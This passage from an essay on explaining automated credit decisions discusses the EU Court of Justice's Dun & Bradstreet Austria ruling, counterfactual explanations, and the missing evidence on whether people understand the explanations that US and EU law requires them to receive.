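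In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held on 27 February that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

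The Court's suggestion is very like a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter and colleagues had proposed this use of counterfactuals in 2017. But the Court didn't make them compulsory. A firm could also comply in another way, perhaps by explaining which data mattered and how, as long as the person can follow the explanation. No one can appeal the Court's interpretation, but national courts still have to decide whether a particular explanation is good enough.

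The ruling concerns explanations of the model, not what a person could do to get a better decision. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The data on the expert's list included CK's date of birth, address and sex. If she learned that the firm would have scored her higher at a different age, she might have grounds for a challenge, but she couldn't change her age. Moving house might improve her score without affecting whether she pays her phone bill.

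Both legal systems assume that people will understand what they receive, but neither seems to rely on a measurement of whether they do. The American circular describes educating consumers as one of the law's two main goals, citing court decisions and a 1976 Senate report, but it cites no test of what recipients learned. The European Court set a standard of intelligibility without saying how anyone should check it. The loan experiments of Ramon and colleagues and of Cau and Spano don't provide this evidence either, because neither tested people on their own refusals. A lender could test its letters by asking refused applicants which of several changes would have led to approval and comparing their answers with the model's.
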